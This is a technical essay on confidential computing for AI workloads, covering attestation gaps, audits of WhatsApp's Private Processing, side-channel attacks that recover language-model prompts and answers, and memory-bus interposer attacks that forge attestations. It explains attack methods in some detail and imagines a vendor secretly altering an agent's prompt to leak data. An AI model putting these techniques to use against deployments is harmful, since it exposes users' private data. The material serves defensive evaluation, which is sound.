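On Amazon's service, the firm could compile the firmware and confirm its measurement. But the measurement would be the same whether the disk held the genuine harness or an altered one. Amazon also processed each customer's disk image with a closed-source tool before launch, and the customer could not export the result to inspect it.

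On Azure's ordinary CVMs, a layer of Microsoft's software sat between the CVM and the hardware. The layer requested one report at startup and stored it, so a customer could not put a nonce into the hardware's report. Microsoft also offered a service that checked the reports for customers. That service ran in an enclave, but customers could compare the enclave's measurement only with a value that Microsoft supplied.

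Eisoldt and colleagues conclude that the customer still has to trust the cloud company, and that strictly speaking this makes the services superfluous. That is right for a firm that wants to exclude the cloud company altogether, but it goes a little too far for a firm that trusts Microsoft to write honest firmware and still wants protection from a single prying administrator. They suggest some reasons for the gap, including laws such as the US CLOUD Act, which can compel providers to disclose data. Some customers also use CVMs mainly to keep their business partners from seeing their data, and are willing to trust the cloud company.

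These findings are a year and a half old, so the table is more useful as a list of questions for a provider than as a description of its current services. At the time, Microsoft was developing OpenHCL, an open-source version of its layer, but had not yet put it into these services. If it has since done so, customers may be able to inspect a part of the system that they previously had to trust.

### The service author as attacker

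Suppose the firm finds a cloud where every check works. The software company that wrote the invoice agent then releases an update and gives the firm the new reference value. In the update, a programmer has added a line that sends the payment key to a server abroad. The measurement matches the reference value and the other checks pass, so the key server releases the key to the leaking program.

Attestation cannot catch this, because the firm relied on the author for the reference value, and the author was the attacker. One employee who can approve releases could carry out the attack without the managers' involvement, as could an intruder who has the company's signing keys. A court order could also compel it. The leak is hardest to find if the author sends the leaking version to only one customer, since nobody else will have a copy to examine.

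One answer is to publish the exact image behind each measurement. Anyone can then hash the file and check that the result matches the CVM's measurement. A match proves that researchers are examining the same software that handles the payment key, but they may still miss the leak, because an image consists largely of machine code and may contain a whole operating system.

Source code is easier to review than the image, but then someone has to show that the image came from that source. With a reproducible build, anyone can check this by compiling the published source with the same tools and confirming that the result matches the image bit for bit. Ordinary builds often produce different images because the compiler inserts the date or processes files in a different order each time. A reproducible build rules out a leak that the author added after publishing the source, but not one hidden in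 the source itself.

Neither measure stops the author from preparing a special version for one customer. A transparency log is meant to expose this. It is a public list of releases where entries can be added but not removed, ideally kept by someone other than the author. The key server accepts a measurement only if it comes with the log keeper's signature. The author can still ship a leaking version to one firm, but must first enter it in the log, where other customers may see a release they never received and ask about it.

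The log proves that a release is on record, but somebody still has to read it. If the image isn't published, an entry gives readers only a number and a date, with no software to inspect. A dishonest log keeper could also show the firm one list and everybody else another. Many logs therefore arrange their entries in a Merkle tree, a structure of hashes whose single top value depends on every entry. Observers can compare their top values to detect whether they received different lists.

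The firm can also refuse to approve a new reference value until someone it trusts has reviewed the update, but urgent security fixes then have to wait for the review too.

### WhatsApp's Private Processing

WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so its owner, Meta, cannot read them on its servers. Summarising a long group chat requires a language model, and phones cannot run the larger ones. Private Processing therefore sends the messages a user selects to CVMs in Meta's data centres, which use AMD's SEV-SNP and NVIDIA's confidential GPUs. Meta is both the operator of the machines and the author of the service, yet it promises that it cannot read the messages. The service began with summaries and writing suggestions, so it has far less power to act than the invoice agent. Meta has since used it to build a private chatbot called Incognito Chat and announced Side Chat, which will answer questions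 about a conversation in progress, according to *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026).

In an engineering post of April 2025, Meta names three kinds of attacker:

- malicious or compromised insiders with access to its infrastructure;
- third parties or suppliers with access to parts of the infrastructure;
- malicious users who target other users.

The list does not include Meta itself, although the post promises that not even Meta can access the messages. The post says that any attempt to change the confidentiality guarantee must either make the system refuse users' data or become publicly discoverable. If Meta decided to break its promise, users might have to rely on someone noticing.

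Before a phone sends any messages, it obtains an anonymous credential, which shows that the request comes from a real WhatsApp app without identifying the user. The request travels through a relay run by another company, Fastly, so Meta does not see the phone's internet address. These steps make it hard for Meta to steer one person's messages to a specially prepared machine.

The phone then opens an encrypted connection that ends inside a CVM. The CVM's certificate for the connection includes the attestation report. The app checks the report much as the firm's key server would, using AMD's root key and the minimum firmware versions built into the app. For each software component, the app also requires a signed entry from the log, which is kept by the internet company Cloudflare.

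The relying party here is an app that Meta wrote. *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025), a review by the security firm NCC Group, notes that the app's source code is not public and that verifying its behaviour would take considerable analysis. A future version of the app could skip the checks. Confer, an AI service from Signal's creator Moxie Marlinspike, also has its client check the TEE before a conversation begins, but it is open source, as Root.cz's *Autor Signalu přišel se šifrovaným AI Confer* reports, so outsiders can read the code more easily.

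### Flaws that auditors found before launch

The security firm Trail of Bits reviewed Private Processing in 2025, before its launch, and the findings became public in April 2026. The firm's report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), lists 28 issues, 8 of them high severity, 4 medium, 4 low and 12 informational. All eight high-severity issues concerned attestation or outsiders' ability to check the software. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, also by Trail of Bits, explains four of them in detail.

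After the hardware had taken the measurement, the CVM read a file of environment variables, which are settings that programs pick up when they start. One variable, LD_PRELOAD, makes Linux load a chosen library into a program. A malicious insider at Meta could have used it to run code inside the CVM that copied every message to another server, and the attestation would still have passed. Meta now restricts which characters the variables may contain and checks for dangerous variables such as LD_PRELOAD.

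The invoice agent could have the same weakness in a less obvious place. If the harness reads the address of the bank's payment interface from an unmeasured file, the operator could replace that address with its own server's. The genuine, correctly measured agent would then send the payment key to the operator's server.

**Unmeasured hardware tables.** An operating system identifies its hardware using ACPI tables, which the hypervisor supplies to a virtual machine. The measurement did not cover these tables. A malicious hypervisor could have added tables for fake devices with access to any part of memory, and the CVM's kernel would have granted that access while processing them. The attacker could then have read messages or encryption keys without changing the measurement. Meta wrote a custom bootloader that verifies the tables, so tampering now shows up in the attestation.

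**Self-reported patch levels.** The app checked that the CVM's firmware was recent, but it relied on the version number in the attestation report. An attacker who had compromised old firmware could have made it report a newer version. The app should have checked the firmware version listed in AMD's certificate for the signing key, because compromised firmware cannot forge AMD's signature on the certificate. The app now does this and enforces minimum versions.

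Phones could not tell whether an attestation report was recent, because it contained no timestamp and no random number from the phone. An attacker who broke into one CVM once could have saved its report and connection keys, then set up a fake server anywhere. Phones that reached the fake server would have accepted the old report indefinitely and sent the server their users' messages. Meta now includes in each report the random number that the phone sends when it opens a connection. Trail of Bits recommends tying the report to a value derived from the whole opening exchange.

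The first of the other four high-severity findings was that attestation did not tie a CVM to Meta's own machines. Meta now lists its authorised machines in the log. The second was that the servers running the language models did not verify the GPU's attestation. Meta's CVMs now shut down if the GPU fails its check. The third was that the system did not enforce the log's separate categories for different components. The app now rejects a log entry from the wrong category. The fourth was that outsiders could not reproduce the CVM images.

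Meta fully resolved 16 of the 28 issues before launch and partly addressed four. It left eight open, all of low or informational severity, and gave a reason for each. Trail of Bits describes the problems as gaps in implementation and deployment, and expects other TEE systems to repeat them. That seems likely, since Meta had specialists and outside auditors, and the software company behind an invoice agent may have neither. Trail of Bits says that negative testing, in which developers feed a system malicious input or make its parts misbehave, could have caught many of the issues.

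NCC Group's team spent 115 person-days on the message-summary service in the first half of 2025 and reported 21 findings. Bakos Lang and colleagues also found that the app did not check the firmware version in AMD's certificate. They highlight three other problems:

- The hypervisor could have attached network interfaces to the CVM, through which private data might have leaked.
- An attacker could have kept using an old CVM image with known flaws, because its log entry never became too old. A nonce does not prevent this, since an old image can produce a new report.
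- Meta itself supplied the keys for the anonymous relay connection. By giving particular phones different keys, it could have undermined their users' anonymity.

Meta fixed these three and 13 others. It left one low-risk finding open because of planned development and accepted the risk of the remaining four.

### What users still take on trust

Bakos Lang and colleagues write that even after the fixes, users must trust Meta not to put malicious behaviour into the closed-source components, to guard its signing keys, and not to collude with Cloudflare or Fastly. Those two companies have contracts with Meta but not with WhatsApp's users, so the main deterrent to helping Meta target someone is the damage to their reputation.

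In April 2025, Meta promised a third-party log, copies of the CVM images for researchers and the source code of some components. According to the October 2026 version of its white paper, Meta makes the binaries available to "eligible researchers" but keeps the models and the system prompts (the standing instructions to a model) private. The log contains hashes of these private files, so outsiders can see that a prompt has changed but cannot read it.

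Secret prompts are more worrying in an agent with tools than in a program that only summarises messages. If the invoice agent's author changed its prompt to make it attach the supplier list to every outgoing email, the effect would be much the same as if the code leaked the list. A firm should therefore insist on reading the prompts as well as the source code.

Meta releases a new base image about once a week, and old ones expire within weeks. When an image contains a security fix that a supplier has not yet announced, researchers may have to wait about 90 days to get the image. It may have expired by then, so researchers might not discover a leak until the image had stopped running. The discovery would still expose Meta, but it would not help anyone whose messages had already leaked.

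The log is also weaker than it could be. Meta's white paper describes it as a simple list without a Merkle tree, and Trail of Bits recorded its reliance on one honest log keeper as an informational issue. Trail of Bits also says that Meta has made progress on reproducible builds but that full reproducibility remains difficult.

### The Electronic Frontier Foundation's objection

In September 2026, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, questioned whether TEEs belong in secure messaging at all. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) begin with the mathematical guarantee that end-to-end encryption gives against the company that runs the service. They are less concerned about AI features that run entirely on a phone than about those that need a company's server, for which the industry offers TEEs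 as the solution.

In *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, dkg, writing for the American Civil Liberties Union, similarly argues that the promises of confidential cloud computing are shaky, especially against an adversary as powerful as Meta. People who want AI in their chats should, in dkg's view, run it on their own devices.

The audits support part of this objection. With end-to-end encryption alone, users have to trust the cipher, their phones and the app. With Private Processing, they also have to trust AMD, NVIDIA, a long boot process, Cloudflare, Fastly and Meta's build system. The high-severity flaws were in these additions. Meta has dealt with the known ones, but nobody can rule out others.

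The best reply to this objection is that a TEE should be compared with the realistic alternative, which for a task too heavy for a phone is often an ordinary server whose owner can read everything. As Schneier explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, a cloud server needs readable data to do anything useful with it, unless its owner uses expensive and specialised cryptography. Meta makes a modest version of this argument, acknowledging that Private Processing gives different guarantees from end-to-end encryption and presenting it as an improvement for cases where encryption alone or the phone is not enough. Barczentewicz, in *Meta AI’s Incognito Chat*, adds that people who do not feel safe asking an AI about a worrying symptom may not ask at all, and that a provider's promise of privacy alone is not enough to reassure them.

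This reply is convincing for someone who would otherwise paste messages into an ordinary chatbot. It is less convincing for a group whose messages would otherwise never leave its members' phones, because any member who asks for a summary sends everyone's messages to Meta's servers. WhatsApp has a setting that keeps a chat out of AI features, but somebody has to turn it on.

The firm with the invoice agent is more like the chatbot user, because it had already decided to process its email on a rented server. It can also run its own key server, choose its own reference values and withhold the payment key until someone has reviewed an update. A WhatsApp user has to leave the equivalent decisions to an app that Meta wrote.

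## What can an operator or a neighbour still learn from side channels?

Even if every check on the invoice agent's CVM has passed and the host cannot read its memory, the host can still observe how the agent uses the machine. It supplies the CVM's memory, shares the processor's caches with the CVM and carries its network traffic.

The hypervisor can observe these side channels most directly. A co-tenant, another customer on the same hardware or model service, mostly has to infer what its neighbour is doing from how fast its own requests run. Someone on the network, such as an internet provider, sees only encrypted packets and their sizes and timing.

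### Why encrypted memory leaks

Encryption hides the data at an address, but the host can still find out which addresses a program uses. If the program chooses addresses based on the data, the host can infer the data from them.

A tokenizer can reveal a text through the memory addresses it reads. Language models work with numbers, so the tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up each token's number in a table. To find "Hello", it computes a hash of the word, goes to the matching place in the table and follows a short list of entries until it reaches the right one. A different word leads it to different addresses, so an attacker who can see the addresses but not the data can still work out the word if they have a copy of the table. For most models, they do have a copy, because the vocabulary and the hash function are public.

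Page tables give the host a coarse view of the addresses the guest uses. In Intel's TDX, the trusted module maintains the tables, but the host can have it block some of the guest's pages, because this is needed to move a running virtual machine to another server. If the guest touches a blocked page, the processor stops the guest and reports the page to the host. The host records the page, unblocks it and lets the guest continue, then blocks it again once the guest moves to another page. By repeating this, the host gets an ordered list of the 4-kilobyte pages the guest used.

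Finer detail leaks through the cache, a small, fast memory inside the processor that holds recently used data in 64-byte lines. When the host tries to read a line of a TDX guest's memory, it gets only zeros, but the attempt takes measurably longer if the guest has recently used that line.

### TDXRay

*TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2026) combines the two views to recover prompts from a language model in a TDX machine. The attacker controls the hypervisor but has no accomplice inside the CVM and does not touch the hardware or cause it to malfunction. The victim was llama.cpp, a program for running open models, on a single processor core. The attack was tested on two small models, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, each with about a billion parameters.

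The attacker first has to find the tokenizer's table in the guest's memory. They send prompts that repeat one word about 10 times and then about 20 times, and look for pages whose use doubles. Llama's 128,256 tokens fill 2,175 pages, and locating nearly all of them took about six hours and some 4,000 prompts. Hornetz and colleagues also describe a way to combine words that would need only about 120 prompts. The table stays in place until the program restarts, so the attacker can use the result on every prompt until then. Anyone can email the invoice agent, so its operator could probably send such prompts as invoices, although the harness would mix them with other text.

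The accuracy tests assumed that this search had succeeded. The victim processed 500 one-sentence questions from a public collection, each only once. The tokenizer also looks up many fragments that it then discards, so the team used another language model to pick the question out of the raw trace. They scored each result as

similarity = 1 − (edit distance ÷ length of the longer text)

where the edit distance is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. In a second test, they searched the raw traces of 500 invented customer profiles for exact copies of personal details.

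| Recovered from a single trace | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity, questions | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Questions recovered perfectly | 287 of 500 | 316 of 500 |
| Questions with similarity below 50% | 26 of 500 | 14 of 500 |
| Profiles with number, expiry date and security code of a credit card | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| Profiles with US Social Security number | 90.8% | 99.8% |

Tokenizing a question while the attacker was observing took an average of 62 milliseconds with Llama and 346 milliseconds with Gemma, so a user would hardly notice the delay. A confidential GPU does not prevent the attack, because the tokenizer usually runs on the CPU before the GPU receives anything. Keeping the model's weights secret does not prevent it either if the vocabulary is public.

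These tests used a quiet victim machine and short prompts. The invoice agent's prompts are longer and its harness does more at once, which could make the trace noisier. But agents commonly resend their whole history to the model at every step, so the host might see the same invoice tokenized several times and correct errors by comparing the traces. Hornetz and colleagues measured neither effect.

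The team tested one defence. They put Llama's vocabulary into a data-oblivious map, a table whose lookups look the same to an observer whatever the word. Each lookup became 53 to 369 times slower, depending on the size of the entries, but still took only microseconds. For short prompts, this delay is much shorter than the time the model needs to answer. The team measured the slowdown on a desktop processor, outside a CVM, and expects that long prompts will need a more efficient method. The defence would therefore slow down an agent, which typically has longer prompts, more than a simple chatbot.

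They also propose two defences that they did not test. A secret, randomised hash function would make the table harder to map, and a monitor inside the CVM would raise an alarm when page faults or cache misses become unusually frequent.

### Leaks beyond the tokenizer

An oblivious tokenizer leaves other parts of the model's software exposed. *SparSEEty* (Jo, Park and colleagues, 2026) attacks a shortcut that some programs use to run models on ordinary processors. These programs save time by not reading the weights of the many neurons that contribute nothing for a given token, so which weights they read depends on the text.

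Jo and colleagues recovered both prompts and answers from a TDX machine with 16 virtual processors by watching just 100 neurons in the model's first layer. The recovered text scored above 0.95 for all five models and all five sets of prompts on BLEU, which measures from 0 to 1 how many word sequences two texts share. Monitoring slowed the model by 3.7% to 7.2%. The attacker needs a copy of the underlying model but, unlike in TDXRay, does not have to send it any prompts.

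The attack works only where the main processor runs at least part of the model with this shortcut. When a GPU handled the busier half of the neurons, three of the five models still leaked their text completely, while the score for one fell to 0.03. Running the whole model on a confidential GPU prevents this leak. Switching off the shortcut also prevents it, but the model can then take up to twice as long.

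Credentials can leak too. In *TDXploit*, Rauscher, Wilke and colleagues (2025) advanced a TDX guest one instruction at a time despite Intel's countermeasure. By combining this with a cache attack, they recovered a TOTP secret, the stored value that generates one-time login codes, from a single trace. The invoice agent would hold such a secret if its mailbox required these codes. Each step takes 3.7 milliseconds, so Hornetz and colleagues think a time limit on the program would easily expose the attack. They also say Intel has announced plans to fix the flaw.

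### Who should stop the leaks?

The chip makers leave most of this to software. Intel's security notice *TDXRay* (2026) attributes the leak to "architecturally permitted observation" of shared resources and says that software inside the TEE can mitigate it by following Intel's guidance. AMD's *TDXRay* (May 2026) classes the techniques as known, documented and out of scope for SEV-SNP. It recommends constant-time algorithms, whose running time does not depend on the secret, and code that avoids choosing memory addresses based on secrets.

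Hornetz and colleagues explain on their website that the four signals TDXRay uses rely on Intel features. But a hypervisor can also track page accesses under AMD's SEV-SNP, and AMD excludes such tracking from its threat model.

Hornetz and colleagues propose two hardware changes. The first would let customers disable the page-blocking function, since many CVMs never need to move between servers. The second would make the cache keep host and guest data apart even when both use the same physical address, which would remove the delay that their attack measures. The conference's reviewers noted that nobody had tested these changes, and the cache change requires new chips.

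Intel is right that software can close the leak in TDXRay, and the oblivious tokenizer is an example. The approach has also worked in cryptography. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, still contains an AES implementation that leaks its key through table lookups, but disables it by default. But cryptographic routines are short, and specialists maintain them. The invoice agent's harness includes mail parsers, document readers and database software, and almost all of this code chooses which memory addresses to access based on the data. Nobody is likely to rewrite it all to run in constant time, so the vendors' advice can protect a few valuable secrets but leaves most of the agent's data exposed to a determined operator.

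The firm's most useful precaution is to keep the payment key out of the prompt, so that the tokenizer never handles it. The model only has to request a payment, and the harness can add the key when it calls the bank. The code that uses the key should run in constant time, and the firm should ask the service author to confirm this. The firm should also ask whether the tokenizer is oblivious, since invoices still pass through it. Restarting the model's software every few hours would force an attacker to search for the table again, though the faster search method might make this only a small obstacle.

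### What a neighbour can learn

A co-tenant lacks the hypervisor's power to stop the CVM and block its pages. In *I Know What You Said*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested an unprivileged program running on the same computer as a language model. The program opened the model's file, so the operating system let both programs share one copy in memory. The model's embedding table holds a row of numbers for each token, and the program timed its own reads to find out which rows the model had just used. Against llama.cpp, the recovered answers were 94.8% similar to the originals, and the recovered prompts were 82.7% similar.

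A CVM does not normally share its private memory with another customer's machine, so the method should not work between them. It could work between two programs in the same CVM, such as the agent and a plug-in, if both can open the model file. A neighbour in a separate virtual machine may still be a threat, because some cache attacks do not need shared memory. Gao and colleagues did not test how much text such a neighbour could recover.

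Customers who share a model service can also leak data to each other through the service itself. As a model reads a prompt, it computes intermediate values for every token. Many services keep these in a key-value (KV) cache and reuse them when another prompt starts with the same text. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) explains how the service recognises a repeated opening. It divides the prompt into blocks and labels each block with a hash H:

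h₀ = H(first block of tokens)

hⱼ = H(hⱼ₋₁, next block of tokens)

Each label depends on the block and everything before it, but not on the customer. A customer can therefore send a guess and time the response. If the answer starts sooner than usual, someone else has probably sent a prompt with the same opening. An attacker could not realistically guess a whole invoice this way, but if every prompt starts with the same instructions and then names a supplier, they could try a short list of likely suppliers, provided the name completes a block.

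If the service author served all its customers from one model in one CVM, encrypting the memory would not stop one customer from attacking another, because the attacker only has to send prompts and time the answers. Adding a customer number to the first hash would separate the customers, but the service would then have to process their common instructions once for each customer. Jo and colleagues rule out such attacks by assuming that each customer has a private CVM, which a firm can also ask for.

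### What packet sizes and timing reveal

An observer on the network can use the lengths of encrypted messages. The usual encryption for web traffic adds only a constant number of bytes:

size of encrypted message = size of original message + constant

Chatbots often send an answer piece by piece as the model writes it, so the packet sizes follow the lengths of the words. According to *NetEcho* (2025), an observer can still estimate the number of tokens when a packet contains several, as long as packets arrive at steady intervals.

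*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) tested whether this reveals the topic of a conversation. The researchers sent 28 commercial models many versions of a question about the legality of money laundering, mixed with more than 11,000 unrelated questions. For 17 models, a classifier scored over 98% on a measure that combines how many target conversations it finds with how many of its alarms are correct. They projected that if one conversation in 10,000 were about the target topic, an observer could pick out 5% to 20% of those conversations for 17 models, with almost no false alarms.

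That is a projection for a single topic that the classifier had trained on. Some providers have since added countermeasures. McDonald and Bar Or tested random padding, grouping several tokens into a packet, and inserting extra packets. Each made the attack less accurate, but none stopped it.

The invoice agent's model runs on the same machine as its harness, so an outside observer would see this stream only if a bookkeeper read the agent's answers as they appeared. But agents also pause while a tool runs and send bursts of data when it finishes. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) used such patterns in encrypted traffic between users and agents to identify, with 94.1% accuracy, which of five kinds of activity an agent was performing and, with 86.7% accuracy, which of 50 known agents a person was using. They also tried to infer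 people's occupations from the agents they use. In a test based on the stated preferences of 49 real participants, the correct occupational group out of 12 was among the top three guesses 69.1% of the time.

*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) studied teams of two to five agents working on ten kinds of task, including bargaining, coding and contract analysis. A classifier identified the task from the traffic between the agents and their model about 86% of the time, against 10% for random guessing. It was still right 54% to 59% of the time without any size information, so padding every packet to the same length would not fully hide the task. With traffic from only one agent, it was right 66.5% or 78% of the time, depending on how the team was organised.

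These were laboratory tests with one local model, and the classifier had seen examples of all ten tasks. When the team was organised differently than in training, accuracy fell to 52%. A real observer would also meet unfamiliar tasks, so accuracy would probably be lower on real networks. On the other hand, Pouryousef and colleagues hid the network addresses from the classifier, which a real observer can usually see.

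### What the tool calls give away

Because an agent's model picks each tool call after reading the text, the order of the calls can reveal something about that text.

The host carries the invoice agent's packets and can see where each one goes. If the agent contacts the mail server, then the accounts database and then the bank, it has probably paid an invoice. If it stops after the database, it has probably rejected one. The operator could estimate how many payments the firm makes each month by counting connections to the bank. These examples are inferences from how networks work. Zhang and colleagues observed traffic between users and agents, and Pouryousef and colleagues observed traffic between agents and a model, but neither team tested what a CVM's host could learn from a sequence of destinations.

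The host also sees which disk sectors a CVM requests, even if encryption hides their contents, and Jo and colleagues used this as an additional source of information. If the harness keeps a separate file for each supplier, the operator might infer from repeated requests for the same sectors that a supplier has written again, but these requests would not reveal the supplier's name.

The firm could send all tool calls through a relay on its own premises, so that the operator sees only one destination. It could also pay approved invoices in one batch at a fixed hour, or have the agent make dummy calls. These measures add delay and expense, and a firm that pays ordinary bills may reasonably decide that the number of payments is not worth hiding. A firm whose agent is preparing a takeover has more reason to use them, because a connection to the target company's document store could reveal the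 plan.

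## Does it hold against someone with physical access?

The operator has physical access to the server as well as control of the hypervisor. It owns the building, and its technicians routinely open servers to replace failed parts. One of them could fit a device between the invoice agent's processor and its memory. ANSSI's example of an attacker with physical access is a malicious cloud company. The attacker may therefore work for the same company that the firm bought a CVM to exclude.

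The agent's data is readable inside the processor and encrypted on the memory bus, the wiring between the processor and the memory modules. An attacker with physical access can plug an interposer, a small circuit board, between a module and its slot to record or alter the signals. AMD's ciphertext hiding does not prevent this, because it only controls what the hypervisor gets when it reads memory through the processor.

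### How an observer reads encrypted memory

Server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. An observer without the key can use this to match ciphertexts to the data they encrypt. Suppose the harness always uses the same 16 bytes of memory to record whether it approved the current invoice. The observer sees one of two ciphertexts at that address. They email one invoice that the agent is sure to reject, note which ciphertext appears, and can then read every later decision.

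Intel (2026) describes such dictionaries in a technical paper on its memory protections. Intel's encryption keeps data confidential from a physical attacker who sees the ciphertext only once, such as a thief who reads the memory after a reset. It is not reliable against someone who watches the data change. Programmers can mix random values into sensitive data, but doing this once only makes the dictionary longer. The random value has to change at every write, which takes extra memory.

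### TEE.fail

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, October 2025) demonstrated the first interposer attack on server-grade DDR5, the memory in current servers. The team's equipment cost less than $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of around $170,000. They built the interposer from second-hand supplies with tweezers and simple soldering irons, and recorded its signals with an outdated logic analyser.

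Their set-up could watch only one memory channel, but Intel requires at least eight memory modules to enable TDX or SGX. The team worked out which addresses go to which module, then changed the host's operating system to place the pages they wanted on the module they were watching. They also flushed the processor's caches to force data onto the bus, and controlled the victim's execution so that the analyser recorded at the right moment. These steps require control of the host's software as well as physical access to the hardware. The operator has both, but a technician acting alone may have only physical access.

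The main target was the key with which an Intel machine vouches for its attestations. A small Intel enclave uses that key to sign, and the enclave's memory passes over the same bus. The signature scheme, ECDSA, picks a fresh secret number k for each signature and multiplies a point on an elliptic curve by it. To save time, the program first fills a table with 2ʷ multiples of the point, then reads k in pieces of w bits and uses each piece to choose an entry. If w is 4, the table has 16 entries. An observer with a dictionary of their ciphertexts can recognise the chosen entry and so learns four bits of k. With all of k, a single signature gives away the long-term private key d:

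d = (s·k − z) ÷ r (mod n)

Here r and s are the two halves of the signature, z is derived from the hash of the signed message, and n is a public constant of the curve.

| Target | What the team did | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Intel TDX and SGX | Extracted the machine's certification key | They could sign reports for software with no protection |
| BuilderNet, an Ethereum service that runs on TDX | Extracted configuration secrets | A dishonest operator could trade ahead of users without detection |
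| dstack, a toolkit for running containers in TDX | Forged the TDX report and presented a GPU attestation from another computer | A language model's front end passed NVIDIA's attestation while running unprotected |
| Secret, a smart-contract network that runs on SGX | Took one node's private key straight from its enclave | They obtained the master key that all the nodes share |
| AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5 | Extracted signing keys from OpenSSL inside a CVM | Ciphertext hiding did not stop an observer on the bus |

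The AMD result is narrower than the Intel one, because the team took keys from a program inside the CVM but not the key that signs AMD's attestations. It still matters for the invoice agent. The OpenSSL code leaked even though it ran in constant time, because a repeated value produces a repeated ciphertext.

### Why a stolen attestation key is worse than a stolen secret

A thief who takes the payment key from memory can rob one firm until the bank cancels the key. Stealing an attestation key instead lets the thief forge the reports that the firm's key server relies on. The thief runs an ordinary program on an unprotected machine and writes a report containing the measurement of the approved release, the key server's nonce and the thief's own public key. The stolen key gives the report a valid signature, so the key server sends the thief the payment key. The thief can do the same to any other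 firm that accepts reports signed with that attestation key.

The thief also doesn't need to have touched the server that the firm rents. If the firm checks only that the chip is genuine, a key from a second-hand server in a garage works just as well, and the guards at the operator's data centre make no difference. The thief still has to get the firm to connect to the fake machine, which would be easy for the operator because it carries the firm's network traffic.

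*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, puts the TEE.fail attack at about 15 minutes. The TDX report forged in the attack contained nonsensical measurements, yet Intel's standard check gave it the highest trust level, "UpToDate". A firm that compared the measurements with its reference values would have rejected that report, but the forger could have copied the right values.

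The forgery also undermines confidential GPUs, because the firm relies on the CVM to check the GPU and encrypt the link to it. In the dstack attack, the GPU's attestation was genuine but came from another computer, and there was no honest CVM to detect the mismatch. The invoice agent's emails could pass through an unprotected model in the same way, while the firm saw valid attestations for both chips.

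### WireTap, Battering RAM and a software-only successor

Two other interposer attacks from 2025 targeted SGX on older Intel servers with DDR4 memory. One of them, WireTap, also from Georgia Tech and Purdue, read traffic on the memory bus and used it to build a dictionary, much as TEE.fail later did on DDR5. According to the Ritual engineer's essay, WireTap cost under $1,000 and took less than 45 minutes.

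Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, altered the signals. According to Intel, the attack's interposer made several addresses lead to the same place in memory, which let the attackers read and write data inside SGX. After an earlier attack called BadRAM, AMD added a firmware check that looks for such aliases when a server starts. Battering RAM's interposer can get past a startup check by creating the aliases later.

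*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on EPYC Milan, an older generation of AMD server chips. The attackers first ran their own code on the Secure Processor by exploiting a flaw in how it decrypts firmware. They then used weak access controls on the chip's fuses, which store permanent secrets, to read the seed for its attestation key. Someone with the seed could presumably sign false reports that a chip is running the newest firmware. Physical security does not stop this attack, so a firm that can choose its hardware has good reason to avoid Milan.

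### Can better hardware fix this?

Intel's SGX once resisted dictionary attacks on desktop chips because it varied the encryption at every write, so a repeated value did not produce a repeated ciphertext. But it protected at most 512 megabytes of memory, and Intel switched to deterministic encryption on servers to reach a terabyte. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot change the encryption engine in existing chips through a microcode update, and they expect bus attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future. In *TEE Anchor* (September 2026), Sakurai likewise judged it unrealistic to wait for a hardware fix.

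Newer Intel servers have an optional integrity mode, which stores a short check value with each 64 bytes of memory and detects many alterations. It takes up space otherwise used for correcting memory errors, so the server becomes somewhat less reliable. Intel sets out what each mode achieves with SGX or TDX:

| Protection | Against software, both modes | Against physical attack, standard mode | Against physical attack, integrity mode |
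|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Yes | Partial | Partial |
| Integrity | Yes | No | Partial |
| Against replay of old data | Yes | No | No |

The integrity mode makes attacks like Battering RAM harder but does not stop someone from listening to memory traffic, so asking for it would do little to protect the firm against TEE.fail.

### Different readings of the same product

AMD and Intel both consider physical attacks out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigation for SEV-SNP for this reason. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) maintains the company's earlier position. Intel had published the limits of its encryption in 2021.

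The Confidential Computing Consortium's list, which puts bus monitoring in scope, describes what a TEE should achieve in general, while a chip maker's threat model sets out which attacks the chip a customer rents is designed to stop. A buyer who reads only the Consortium's list could reasonably conclude that a CVM on an AMD machine keeps out a technician with an interposer, but AMD's threat model leads to the opposite conclusion.

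Companies that build on the chips add to the confusion. Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) collects several of their statements. Cloudflare describes AMD's memory encryption as protection if someone steals a server, which fits the hardware fairly well, since a thief normally sees the memory only once. Anthropic, discussing TEEs for chat sessions, described an enclave that "includes protections against physical attacks". Meta, paraphrasing the Consortium, listed the infrastructure's owner and "anyone else with physical access to the hardware" among the attackers a TEE resists. Meta uses SEV-SNP for WhatsApp, but AMD doesn't promise that SEV-SNP resists those attackers.

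*AMD SEV-SNP*, a primer from August 2026, argues that the interposer attacks "confirm rather than refute" the decision to leave physical attacks out of the threat model. That is a fair defence of AMD's documentation, but it doesn't help the firm, which wanted protection from the operator, because the operator has physical access to the servers in its own building. Before buying, the firm should ask whether "physical protection" covers a running server or only stolen parts.

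### ANSSI's verdict and the argument from cost

ANSSI judges that confidential computing is not secure enough against targeted attacks by a hostile administrator, partly because chip makers exclude physical attacks from their threat models. Customers who follow its advice and switch to their own machines therefore have to secure them physically, though ANSSI encourages them to use confidential computing there too.

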